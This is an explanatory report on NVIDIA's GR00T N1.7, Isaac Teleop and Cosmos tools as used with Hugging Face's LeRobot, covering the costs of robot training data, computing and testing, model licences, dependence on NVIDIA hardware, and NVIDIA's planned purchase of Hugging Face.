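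Another solution is to let a simulator handle the physics. Transfer from a simulated recording does this, because the simulator has already calculated where the cup goes and the world model only changes its appearance. Docca describes two similar NVIDIA projects. GRAIL uses world models to help produce 3D objects and scenes that can run in a simulator, and the Video to Data workflow turns human video into simulated robot demonstrations. Simulators have weaknesses with friction and soft materials, but they don't let a solid cup pass through a solid finger unless something is wrong with the set-up.

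The measured gains don't yet resolve the objection for synthetic training data. The improvements in OpenWAM and GR00T 2 came from training on real video, and the scores for Cosmos 3 compare whole policies that differ in many ways. None of these results isolates the effect of adding filtered, generated video to a fixed set of real demonstrations. A developer can measure that effect by training one policy on the real demonstrations and another on the same demonstrations plus the generated video, then testing both on the robot.

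## Do these tools cut the cost of training robots?

The tools probably save engineering time, but neither company has published a measurement of how much. Savings on demonstrations and computing are less certain. The trade site IT Brief said in its summary of the July announcement that developers "could cut" the costs of training robots and collecting data. NVIDIA wrote that "costly and fragmented resources" can hold developers back, and offered Cosmos 3 for cases where real data is too expensive to collect, but it didn't give costs from before or after using the tools.

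Any saving depends on what a developer would have used instead. LeRobot users could already download GR00T N1.5, π0 and SmolVLA and record demonstrations with a leader arm, so the fair comparison is with those options rather than with building everything from scratch.

| Cost | What could lower it | What could raise it |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment | Simulated robots; one headset for several kinds of robot | The headset and an NVIDIA graphics card |
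| Operator time | Pretraining, simulation or generated data, if they reduce the demonstrations needed | Slow or unfamiliar controls |
| Computing | Starting from NVIDIA's pretrained weights | A larger model to fine-tune |
| Engineering | One data format and one set of commands | Separate installation; settings for each robot |
| Testing | Isaac Lab-Arena; models that score videos | Real trials to confirm the simulated ones |

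### Robots, headsets and workstations

The biggest price difference is between robots, and it has little to do with NVIDIA. Cadene and colleagues list the cost of parts for the open designs that LeRobot supports:

| Robot | Parts |
|---|---|
| SO-100 or SO-101 arm | about €225 |
| The same, two-armed | about €550 |
| LeKiwi, a wheeled robot with an arm | about €230 |
| HopeJR, a humanoid arm and hand | about €500 |
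| Koch v1.1 arm | about €670 |
| ALOHA, a two-armed research robot | about €21,000 |

ALOHA costs about 38 times as much as a pair of SO arms. These prices don't include assembly, and an SO arm can't do everything an ALOHA can, but a beginner could already start for a few hundred euros before July.

Isaac Teleop adds to the cost. According to NVIDIA's *System Requirements*, it needs a computer with an NVIDIA graphics card even to control a real robot without running a simulation. A VR headset costs extra. Meta launched the Quest 3 at $500 in 2023, roughly twice the cost of an SO-101's parts. A leader arm can replace the headset, but LeRobot supports leader arms without Isaac Teleop. Someone who owns only an SO-101 is therefore more likely to spend money on Isaac Teleop than save money by using it. It makes more financial sense for a laboratory that already has a headset and wants to use it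 with several robots.

Recording in simulation removes the cost of the robot but requires a much more powerful computer. NVIDIA recommends a high-end Threadripper processor with one RTX 6000 Pro or two older RTX 6000 cards. In *System requirements CloudXR Teleoperation*, one forum user, pleines, estimated that such a workstation would cost $25,000. People who use only a headset can run the simulation on a rented machine. Hugging Face's *Pricing and Billing* lists an RTX Pro 6000 at $2.75 an hour, so $25,000 would pay for about 9,000 hours. This is only a rough comparison, because Hugging Face's service is for computing jobs and may not suit live VR.

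### Operators and computing: a worked example

*How to Train Your Robot* (Potter, 2026) describes expense as probably the biggest drawback of teleoperation, because every recording occupies both a robot and a person. US job adverts offer $20–25 an hour for a *Robot Teleoperator* in Austin, $30 for a *Humanoid Robot Operator*, and $35–40 for a *Humanoid Robot Pilot* at Figure, a humanoid maker. In June 2026, ZipRecruiter showed a range of $15 to $45 an hour for robot teleoperation, with a middle figure of $28.

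Operators spend much of their paid time resetting the scene. The Miami Herald's *Silicon Valley's humanoid robots are learning how to do your job* describes Fernando Flores, who can spend eight hours a day making robot arms pour coffee. After each pour, he checks for spills, empties the mug back into the pot by hand and starts again. If each cycle took two minutes, he would complete 240 in a day, which fits the newspaper's "hundreds of times".

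The example below uses that assumed pace of two minutes per demonstration, including resets, and a wage of $25 an hour. It is an illustration, not a measured project:

$$400 \times 2\ \text{min} = 13.3\ \text{h}, \qquad 13.3\ \text{h} \times \$25 \approx \$333$$

Fifty demonstrations would take 1.7 hours and cost about $42. Each demonstration costs about 83 cents.

The apple task's full training run takes four to eight hours on eight L40S processors, which Hugging Face rents as a set for $23.50 an hour. Hugging Face's *Compute HW Guide for LeRobot Training* gives rough times for training several policies on 50 demonstrations, but not for GR00T. The table therefore uses the guide's figure for π0 and π0.5, which need about as much memory as GR00T. That run takes four to eight hours on an A100, at $2.50 an hour. ACT takes one to two hours on an L4, at 80 cents an hour.

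| | 400 demonstrations, GR00T N1.7 | 50 demonstrations, large VLA | 50 demonstrations, ACT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator time | $333 | $42 | $42 |
| One training run | $94–188 | $10–20 | $1–2 |
| Operator's share of the total | 64–78% | 68–81% | 96–98% |

In all three cases, operator time costs more than computing if the team trains only once. A team that retrains GR00T N1.7 on the same 400 demonstrations would have spent more on computing than on operators by its second, third or fourth run, depending on how long each run takes. Training more than once is reasonable because NVIDIA expects results to vary by several percentage points between runs.

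GR00T N1.7 also costs more to train than a small policy. Hugging Face says it needs about 24 to 40 GB of memory, against 2 to 6 GB for ACT. A hobbyist, suyang99, trained a small policy on a Jetson in four to five hours, using less than 2 GB and no rented processor. People like this have almost no computing cost left to cut. In the example, moving from ACT to a large VLA adds about $9 to $18 per run, so the larger model has to save roughly 11 to 22 demonstrations to cover its extra cost. That is easy to achieve if pretraining works well on the robot being trained.

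#### How the result changes with wages and equipment

The 400 demonstrations would cost $200 at $15 an hour, or $600 at $45 an hour. In China, though, they can cost less than one training run on the eight rented processors. TMTPost's *日薪120元，我给机器人当“老师”* (2026) reports that a data collector there earned 120 yuan a day, so two days' work would cost 240 yuan, or about $34 at 7 yuan to the dollar.

A data supplier told KION that US wages can be up to three times those in Vietnam or India, but that some customers still pay more for recordings from US households because kitchens and even brooms differ between countries.

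The recording device also affects the cost. In Shen and colleagues' test of delicate tasks, new operators completed 3.4 successful demonstrations in ten minutes with VR and 7.1 with a leader arm. At those speeds, 400 demonstrations would cost about $490 with VR and $235 with a leader arm, not counting resets. The $255 difference is more than the cost of the longest training run in the example. VR may do better on sturdier objects, so a developer should time a few recordings with each device before choosing one.

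Rejected recordings also raise the cost. As Potter understands it, only a fraction of teleoperation data is useful for training. If a team kept half of its recordings, 400 good ones would cost $667.

Live in the Future's *It Costs $26.5 Million a Year to Train a Humanoid Robot's Brain* (2026), a blog post, estimates a cost of $2.55 per recording at US wages, higher than the 83 cents used here. It relies on second-hand reports that AgiBot's 200 operators in Shanghai each produce 150 to 250 usable recordings a day, and it assumes that each works 17 hours a day. If each operator made 200 recordings in an eight-hour day at the same wage, the cost would be $1.20 per recording, much closer to 83 cents.

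### Testing can cost more than the demonstrations

A developer who runs 100 trials on a real robot, again at two minutes each, spends $83 on operator time, twice the cost of recording 50 demonstrations. A thousand trials would cost $833, more than recording the 400 demonstrations and training on them once.

Simulation could save a lot here. A thousand 12-second attempts at the apple task take 3.3 hours. Simulating them in real time would cost about $9 on a rented RTX Pro 6000, and nobody would have to put the apple back after each attempt. Running several scenes at once could lower the cost further. But simulators can rank policies in the wrong order, so a developer still needs some real trials before relying on a policy. Building the simulated scene also takes engineering time, which may not be worthwhile for a task that needs only 20 checks.

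The reward models in LeRobot 0.6.0 can score videos of real trials, which could spare someone from judging each one. But they don't reset the objects between trials, and a person may need to stay near a real robot anyway. LeRobot's correction mode makes better use of that person's paid time, because they can test the policy and collect training data in the same hour. However, an attempt that succeeded only because a person stepped in can't count as a success for the policy.

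### How many demonstrations can pretraining and simulation save?

The most direct test would be to train two versions of a policy, one pretrained and one not, on 10, 25, 50 and 100 demonstrations, and compare how many each needs to reach the same success rate. NVIDIA's announcement and its post-training tutorial for GR00T N1.7 don't include this comparison. The tutorial uses 400 demonstrations of a single pick-and-place task, so pretraining doesn't seem to have made operators unnecessary. NVIDIA doesn't say how well the policy would do with fewer demonstrations.

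LeRobot's examples use less data, but they don't show whether the tools cut training costs either. When Hugging Face added GR00T N1.5, its real-robot example used 25 demonstrations of two SO-100 arms passing a cube. At the pace assumed above, that is 50 minutes of work, or about $21. Hugging Face reports a successful evaluation but gives no success rate, and it didn't test a policy without GR00T's pretraining.

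EgoScale comes closer to answering this because it compared models with and without pretraining, but it mostly held the number of demonstrations fixed and measured the gain in performance. Its one-demonstration results also relied on 100 human recordings per object. GR00T 2 succeeded with five demonstrations per task. At about $4 of operator time per demonstration, that would be a large saving for a robot whose movements the model has already been trained on.

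#### Recording people instead of robots

One way to cut costs is to record a person doing the task by hand. Researchers at the University of Maryland tested a system called HumanEgo on four real-world tasks. According to UMIACS, the university's computing institute, the system succeeded 92.5 per cent of the time on average with 30 minutes of human demonstrations per task, and 75 per cent with 15 minutes. It outperformed training on robot teleoperation data collected over the same amount of time by 41 per cent, though UMIACS doesn't specify whether this is a relative gain or percentage points.

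At $25 an hour, half an hour of recording costs $12.50 and doesn't occupy a robot. The shorter recording would save another $6.25 but lower the success rate by 17.5 percentage points, which is rarely worthwhile.

Shen and colleagues found the opposite with their handheld device. Teleoperation gave the better policy for roughly equal collection time. HumanEgo's method differs a good deal from theirs, with extra training objectives, such as predicting how objects will move, that are meant to extract more from each recording. Both studies suggest that the number of demonstrations is misleading on its own, because a human recording may be quicker to make but teach the robot less.

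NVIDIA's framework can record people without a robot, but LeRobot's Isaac Teleop example can't. HumanEgo is therefore evidence about what such recordings could save, but it doesn't show whether the July integration saves anything.

#### What simulation can replace

Some skills can be learned in simulation without any demonstrations. According to Understanding AI, Figure trained a humanoid to walk by reinforcement learning, using millions of simulated attempts, before moving the result to a real robot. The same method may not work for handling cloth or food, which are harder to simulate.

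Simulation can also generate new demonstrations from recorded ones. NVIDIA equated the 780,000 trajectories it generated for the first GR00T to 6,500 hours of human demonstration, which would have cost $162,500 at $25 an hour. Treating that amount as a saving assumes that a robot learns as much from an hour of simulated data as from an hour of real data. It also ignores the cost of building the scenes and recording the original demonstrations.

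#### When more data doesn't help

*Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, a 2025 study summarised by Live in the Future, collected over 40,000 demonstrations and ran more than 15,000 real trials. Policies performed better in new situations as the number of training environments and objects grew. Once there were enough demonstrations for a given environment or object, adding more had minimal effect.

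With varied data, the total cost could be small. Four people collected enough data for two tasks in one afternoon, and the trained policies succeeded about 90 per cent of the time in new places with new objects. If the afternoon lasted four hours, the work took 16 hours in total and would cost $400 at $25 an hour, or $200 per task. The 400 demonstrations in the worked example cost more, and if they all show the same apple, plate and shelf, they may prepare the robot for little else.

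Similarly, mixing in data from other sources can fail when the new data doesn't cover what the policy lacks. Extra teleoperated demonstrations barely changed the pillow results in Tao and colleagues' study, and *EgoVerse* found little benefit from a small amount of human video alone. Someone else's recordings may be free to download, but storing, cleaning and training on them costs money, so a developer should check that they improve success on the actual task.

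### What shared data costs to reuse

Preparing data can cost more than collecting it. An unnamed industry expert estimated for the newsletter ChinaTalk that an hour of human video costs about 100 yuan to film and 500 to 700 yuan to prepare for training, according to EconoTimes' *Robot Data Vendors Face High Processing Costs and Resale Limits* (2026). Buyers often specify the lighting, background or movements they want. They may also demand exclusive rights, so the seller can't spread the cost over several customers.

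At these prices of 500 to 700 yuan an hour, preparing EgoScale's 20,854 hours of video would cost between 10 and 15 million yuan, or about $1.5 million to $2.1 million. Anyone who downloads GR00T N1.7 benefits from that video without paying for it. But few LeRobot users would have bought such a dataset. They would have used π0, SmolVLA or ACT, so their saving depends on how many fewer demonstrations GR00T N1.7 needs than those models. It is also unclear how far human video can prepare robots for arbitrary places. Robotics professor Alan Fern called that idea "just very unproven".

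Public LeRobot datasets avoid the exclusive contracts, but their quality varies, and the MolmoAct2 team had to filter them heavily before training. Automatic labelling in LeRobot 0.6.0 could reduce this work, and the reward models can plot a robot's progress during each attempt, which makes stalls and failures easier to spot. Hugging Face hasn't reported how many hours these tools save or how often people have to correct the labels.

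The shared data most clearly helps SO-101 owners through MolmoAct2. Hugging Face offers versions that can run on the arm without new demonstrations, whereas users must first train the base GR00T N1.7 model on their own recordings. The July release notes don't include a success rate for MolmoAct2 used this way, but a user could try it first and record demonstrations only if it performed badly.

### Is integration the larger saving?

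The strongest argument for the July tools is that LeRobot's shared data format and commands remove some of the engineering needed to make incompatible software work together. Cadene and colleagues argue that this engineering takes researchers away from scientific questions.

O*NET OnLine's *National Wages 17-3024.01*, based on US government data for 2025, lists average pay of $35.53 an hour for robotics technicians. At that rate, the $333 spent on recording 400 demonstrations would cover 9.4 hours of a technician's time, and the $42 for 50 demonstrations would cover 1.2 hours. Connecting an unfamiliar robot, converting its data and finding out why its elbow joint moves the wrong way could easily take longer. For a small team working on one or two tasks, integration is therefore likely to save more than any reduction in demonstrations.

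In an article on European robot makers, NVIDIA reports that the company Humanoid cut prototyping time by six weeks using NVIDIA's full set of robotics software, including Isaac Sim and Isaac Lab. If that saved one technician six full weeks of work, it would be worth about $8,500 in wages. The figure comes from the supplier, covers a whole set of tools at one company, and does not concern LeRobot.

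Reducing the number of demonstrations matters more for a team that trains robots on many tasks, because most integration work happens once per robot, while each new task needs its own demonstrations and trials. Suppose LeRobot saves a team 80 hours of a technician's time, worth about $2,800. Cutting the demonstrations from 400 to 50 saves about $290 per task, so the two savings are roughly equal after ten tasks. A company with hundreds of operators would gain far more from a model that learned from fewer examples.

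Users also still have some engineering work to do. CodeForGeek's *NVIDIA Isaac GR00T N1.7 and Newton 1.4 Explained* notes that each machine needs its own configuration, and that a new robot, task or environment usually requires further training on demonstrations in the matching format. The July release also created some work, because anyone moving from GR00T N1.5 to N1.7 has to pay for another training run and repeat testing on the robot with the new policy.

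## How open are the tools, and who controls them?

Developers can read most of the code, download the models' weights and use both in commercial products. But NVIDIA keeps some control by supporting its tools only on its own hardware, and it would gain more by completing its agreed purchase of Hugging Face, which runs LeRobot and the Hub.

| Component | Licence | Training data | NVIDIA hardware |
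|---|---|---|---|
| LeRobot | Apache 2.0 | Not applicable | Not required |
| GR00T N1.7 code | Apache 2.0 | Not applicable | The only kind NVIDIA lists |
| GR00T N1.7 weights | NVIDIA's own model licences | Counted but not named | The only kind NVIDIA lists |
| Isaac Teleop | Public source code | Not applicable | Required |
| CloudXR | NVIDIA end-user agreement | Not applicable | Required |
| Isaac Sim | Apache 2.0 source code, plus parts under NVIDIA's terms | Not applicable | Required |
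| Cosmos 3 | Named on the model card | Described in NVIDIA's paper | The only kind NVIDIA recommends |

Apache 2.0 is a widely used open-source licence that lets people use, change and sell software, provided they keep its notices.

### Which licence covers GR00T N1.7?

NVIDIA's humanoid tutorial describes GR00T N1.7 as released under Apache 2.0, but the model card for the weights lists a different licence. In a Hugging Face thread titled *License not Apache 2.0 ?*, the user hrayo712 pointed out that the licence was Apache 2.0 on the GitHub page but the NVIDIA Open Model License Agreement on the card. The thread has no replies.

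The cards for fine-tuned versions also differ in the licence they list. NVIDIA's *GR00T-H-N1.7* has the same licence as the base model. For the apple-moving version published on 1 July 2026, NVIDIA lists the NVIDIA Open Model Agreement, a newer licence with almost the same name.

Most likely, Apache 2.0 covers the code and NVIDIA's own licences cover the weights. Earlier versions of GR00T had a similar split, which a developer described in a 2025 forum question, *Clarification on GR00T License for Commercial Use*. A company that ships a product should follow the licence on the model card for the exact weights it uses.

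Both NVIDIA licences allow commercial use, let users distribute fine-tuned versions and give NVIDIA no claim to a model's outputs. They differ in how a user could lose those rights. The table compares the October 2025 text with the one NVIDIA (2026) released in April.

| | Open Model License Agreement, 2025 | Open Model Agreement, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Basic grant | Perpetual, but revocable in set cases | Perpetual and irrevocable |
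| User sues anyone, alleging that the model infringes a patent or copyright | Licence ends | Licence ends; also applies to claims about outputs |
| User removes a safety guardrail without a similar replacement | Licence ends | No such term |
| NVIDIA changes the terms to comply with the law | User must accept them or stop using the model | No such term |
| NVIDIA's Trustworthy AI rules | User must follow them | No such term |
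| "Built on NVIDIA Cosmos" notice | Required for Cosmos models | No such term |

The clause on changed terms matters most to a company with robots already in use. If a new law led NVIDIA to update the 2025 licence, the company would have to accept the new text or stop using the model. The clause covers only changes made to meet legal and regulatory requirements, so NVIDIA couldn't use it simply to start charging a fee.

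The Cosmos notice may apply to robots that run GR00T N1.7. The 2025 licence defines a Cosmos model as any multimodal model shared under it. N1.7 takes in images and text, and contains Cosmos-Reason2-2B. A manufacturer using weights under that licence would be safest including the notice in its documentation. The same clause covers AI models trained on a Cosmos model's outputs, so it could also apply to a policy trained on generated video. Whether this applies to Cosmos 3 depends on the licence named on its card.

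The newer licence is better for users in most respects, but it may give them weaker patent rights. The older one grants rights to make, sell and import, which are typical of a patent licence. The newer one lists only rights to copy, adapt, display, perform, sublicense and distribute, and has no explicit patent grant. A company planning to sell robots may want to ask a lawyer whether this difference matters.

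### How much of the training data is public?

GR00T N1.7 is an open-weight model, so people can download the trained network but can't necessarily rebuild it. On the base model's card, NVIDIA reports 13 pretraining datasets and 21.6 million data points in total, but it doesn't name the datasets. An outside team therefore can't use the card to reproduce the pretraining or check whether a test scene was in the data.

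NVIDIA is more open about its fine-tuning data. It names public datasets for the Bridge, DROID and LIBERO versions, and links to the data for GR00T-H. The apple-moving version has a named dataset of 402 demonstrations that people recorded on a real Unitree G1. But the base model's card lists the Bridge dataset as the source for the Fractal version too, which is probably a copying error.

### Does the software need NVIDIA hardware?

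LeRobot doesn't. Cadene and colleagues ran ACT on a MacBook, and the SO-101's motors come from other companies.

Neither of NVIDIA's model licences requires NVIDIA hardware, but in practice developers depend on it. The model cards for N1.7 list only five families of NVIDIA chips and one operating system, Linux. The model runs in PyTorch, which also works on AMD's graphics processors, so a developer may be able to run N1.7 on one, but without NVIDIA's support.

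Developers who switched to other hardware would also lose TensorRT, NVIDIA's software for speeding up networks on its own chips. On an H100, NVIDIA measured 85.8 milliseconds per action chunk in ordinary PyTorch, 48.6 with PyTorch's own compiler and 27.9 with TensorRT. Nearly two-thirds of the saving came from the compiler, which isn't specific to NVIDIA. NVIDIA also supports export to ONNX, an open format that other companies' software can read. Developers could therefore keep some of the speedup on other hardware, though NVIDIA has published no timings on a competitor's chip.

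Isaac Teleop is harder to separate from NVIDIA. Its source code is public, but it requires an NVIDIA graphics card and CloudXR, which has its own end-user agreement. The leader-arm setup in Hugging Face's documentation also starts CloudXR, so the agreement applies even without a headset. Replacing Isaac Teleop is easier than separating it from NVIDIA, because LeRobot's own code does most of the conversion from hand movements to joint commands.

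Isaac Sim also depends on NVIDIA, even though its code is open source. It runs on Omniverse Kit, a software layer that NVIDIA licenses under separate terms, and needs an NVIDIA RTX graphics card. A team that builds all its test scenes in Isaac Sim would have to rebuild them to switch simulators.

### Was GR00T N1.7 the first open, commercially viable model?

NVIDIA's July description of N1.7 as the "first open and commercially viable robot foundation model" is wrong if "viable" means that companies may use it commercially. Physical Intelligence released the code and weights of π0 in February 2025, and Hugging Face released SmolVLA that June, both before N1.7 came out in April 2026. Both developers published their code under Apache 2.0, and businesses can fine-tune and deploy either model. π0 builds on Google's PaliGemma, so Google's terms, which prohibit some uses, also matter. NVIDIA's card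 for the apple-moving version of N1.7 cites the π0 paper as a reference for its flow-matching policy.

If "viable" means good enough for commercial work, the evidence is weak. In independent tests on real robots, N1.7 often failed and didn't consistently beat π0.5.

Whether NVIDIA's narrower claim about humanoid skills holds depends on what counts as a humanoid model. NVIDIA describes what changed most clearly in its *EARLY ACCESS* forum post, where it tells existing GR00T users that commercial licensing "is now included". That was an improvement for people who had tested an earlier GR00T but couldn't deploy it.

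Users who dislike NVIDIA's terms can also switch to other models in LeRobot, such as π0.5, SmolVLA and MolmoAct2. They would have to train and test the new model, but they could reuse their recordings because all these models work with LeRobotDataset.

### NVIDIA's agreement to buy Hugging Face

On 3 September 2026, NVIDIA announced that it would buy Hugging Face for about $12.93 billion. According to PYMNTS, citing Reuters, about $11.9 billion would go to Hugging Face's investors and up to $1 billion to a share scheme to retain employees. NVIDIA expects to complete the purchase in the first half of 2027, if regulators approve it.

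The price is about 86 times Hugging Face's annualised revenue of roughly $150 million. Estrada (2026) concludes in Fortune that NVIDIA is paying mainly for Hugging Face's position at the centre of open-source AI. A year earlier, Hugging Face had turned down a $500 million investment from NVIDIA that would have valued it at $7 billion, as Fortune (2026) reported shortly before the announcement.

Huang (2026), in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, made several promises as NVIDIA's chief executive:

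- Developers will not need NVIDIA computing to build on Hugging Face or deploy through it.
- Hugging Face will keep supporting open models from every developer.
- It will keep supporting other companies' clouds and chips.

Huang also wrote that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, had approached NVIDIA about a sale. In an interview quoted by DW, Hugging Face described the goal as an "independently neutral platform" within NVIDIA.

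These promises appeared in a blog post, with no end date and no outside body to enforce them. Huang has since left the job. Revell's *Nvidia releases quarterly earnings, suggests future plans after Jensen Huang's resignation* (2026) dates the resignation to the week before NVIDIA's 17 November results. The purchase was still on the company's agenda then, since secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026) lists it in a summary of that day's filing.

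NVIDIA then missed the deadline for its full quarterly report. Dina (2026) reported on 5 December, in *Nvidia material weaknesses delay its 10-Q as board probe reaches Puri*, that the company had found serious weaknesses in its internal controls and that its board was investigating. Neither event is known to have changed the terms of the purchase, but a new chief executive will decide how to interpret Huang's promises.

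#### Hugging Face's robot business

NVIDIA would also get a company that makes robots. In 2025, Hugging Face bought the French company Pollen Robotics, which makes Reachy 2, the humanoid that already works with NVIDIA's Jetson Thor, and Reachy Mini, a small desktop robot. The Information's *Hugging Face Is Making A Big Robotics Push* describes this "budding robot business" as secondary to Hugging Face's place in open-source AI but useful to NVIDIA's plans for physical AI.

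After the purchase, one company could own the robot, the computer inside it, the policy, the simulator, the software for recording demonstrations and the site that hosts those demonstrations. This could make the tools work together more smoothly. NVIDIA would also compete with some of the robot makers that use its chips and models, though Hugging Face's robots are a small part of the robot market.

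### The Justice Department's inquiry

The US Justice Department is asking how NVIDIA's purchase of Hugging Face would affect competition in AI. *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* (Stan, 2026) summarises a Reuters report of 28 October, which relied on two unnamed people. Officials reportedly wanted to know whether NVIDIA would "capture a fundamental distribution point for AI" and whether it could use Hugging Face to hurt competitors. CNBC separately confirmed the inquiry but not the specific questions, according to *Reuters Says DOJ Asks How Nvidia-Hugging Face Deal Could Affect AI Rivals* (EconoTimes, 2026).

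The questions come during a wider investigation of NVIDIA that began under President Biden. 鲍 reports in *报道：美国司法部质询英伟达收购Hugging Face一事* that officials have looked at whether NVIDIA offered customers larger supplies of its chips if they also bought its networking equipment and Groq processors. The worry about Hugging Face is similarly that NVIDIA could use a strong position in one product to push another.

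The department has also reviewed NVIDIA's 2025 purchase of SchedMD, which develops open-source software for scheduling jobs on supercomputers. NVIDIA promised to keep that software open too, so how it treats SchedMD's users may be the best available guide to how it would treat LeRobot users.

An inquiry is not a finding of wrongdoing and may not lead to a lawsuit. In the latest update, on 29 October, Yam News reported that the department had not publicly challenged the purchase or issued a "second request", a formal demand for more information that lengthens a merger review.

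### What could NVIDIA steer?

Axios' *Nvidia aims to broaden its AI dominance with Hugging Face deal* (2026) describes the purchase as part of an effort to increase NVIDIA's control over AI software and development tools. NVIDIA could gain more control over the tools LeRobot users rely on in three ways, none of which requires a change of licence.

Someone looking for a robot policy on Hugging Face sees a list of models and will probably try one near the top. If GR00T moved up that list because of who owned it, π0.5 would still be available, but fewer people would find it. Huang promises in his post to support every developer's models, but doesn't say how the site will rank them.

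Beginners tend to copy the example commands, so the tools in those examples become their defaults. Hugging Face's SO-101 example trains ACT, which needs little computing power. If it used GR00T N1.7 instead, many beginners would need a larger graphics processor.

**Hardware support.** A promise not to *require* NVIDIA computing would still hold if new features reached other chips months late, or if bugs on those chips went unfixed. The promise to support other chips is stronger, but it doesn't specify how well they must work. Some of the imbalance in NVIDIA's favor predates the deal, since Hugging Face's training guide already gives its reference times for NVIDIA hardware.

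The Apache 2.0 license allows anyone to fork LeRobot, meaning copy its code and develop it independently. The data format also makes forking easier, because Parquet tables and MP4 videos open in ordinary software. But a fork would start without the Hub's storage, search, user accounts and audience. Somebody would have to pay to host datasets as large as *RoboCap-10k*, and the fork's developers would have to fix security flaws themselves. Forking is therefore realistic for a company or a group of laboratories, but much less so for a hobbyist. The possibility may still restrain NVIDIA, because outside contributors could leave together.

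The other reply is that LeRobot hosts competing models. Most of its VLAs come from other developers, and after the agreement it added FLUX 3 Action, a competitor to Cosmos 3. This is good evidence that Hugging Face hasn't favoured NVIDIA so far. It is weaker evidence that it won't in the future, since NVIDIA doesn't own Hugging Face yet and both companies have a strong reason to look neutral while regulators are asking questions.

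### Which terms protect users whatever happens?

The strongest protection is LeRobot's Apache 2.0 licence, which is perpetual and irrevocable for code already released. A new owner could release future versions under different terms, but couldn't withdraw version 0.7.0 from people who follow its licence. The GR00T code has the same protection.

Of the licences for model weights, the 2026 Open Model Agreement comes closest to being open. It is also irrevocable, and users lose it only if they bring the kind of lawsuit it describes. The 2025 licence is less secure because it has a guardrail clause and lets NVIDIA update the terms. The purchase changes neither licence, since NVIDIA already owns GR00T.

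A licence doesn't oblige anyone to keep a file online. Some fine-tuned versions of N1.7 download Cosmos-Reason2-2B from Hugging Face each time they load, and NVIDIA controls access to that model. A company that depends on N1.7 should store its own copies of the policy, the Cosmos model, the code and the licence text as it read on the day of download, then check that the robot still runs with the internet disconnected. Continued access to CloudXR and the closed parts of Isaac Sim is less secure, because users can't fork them.
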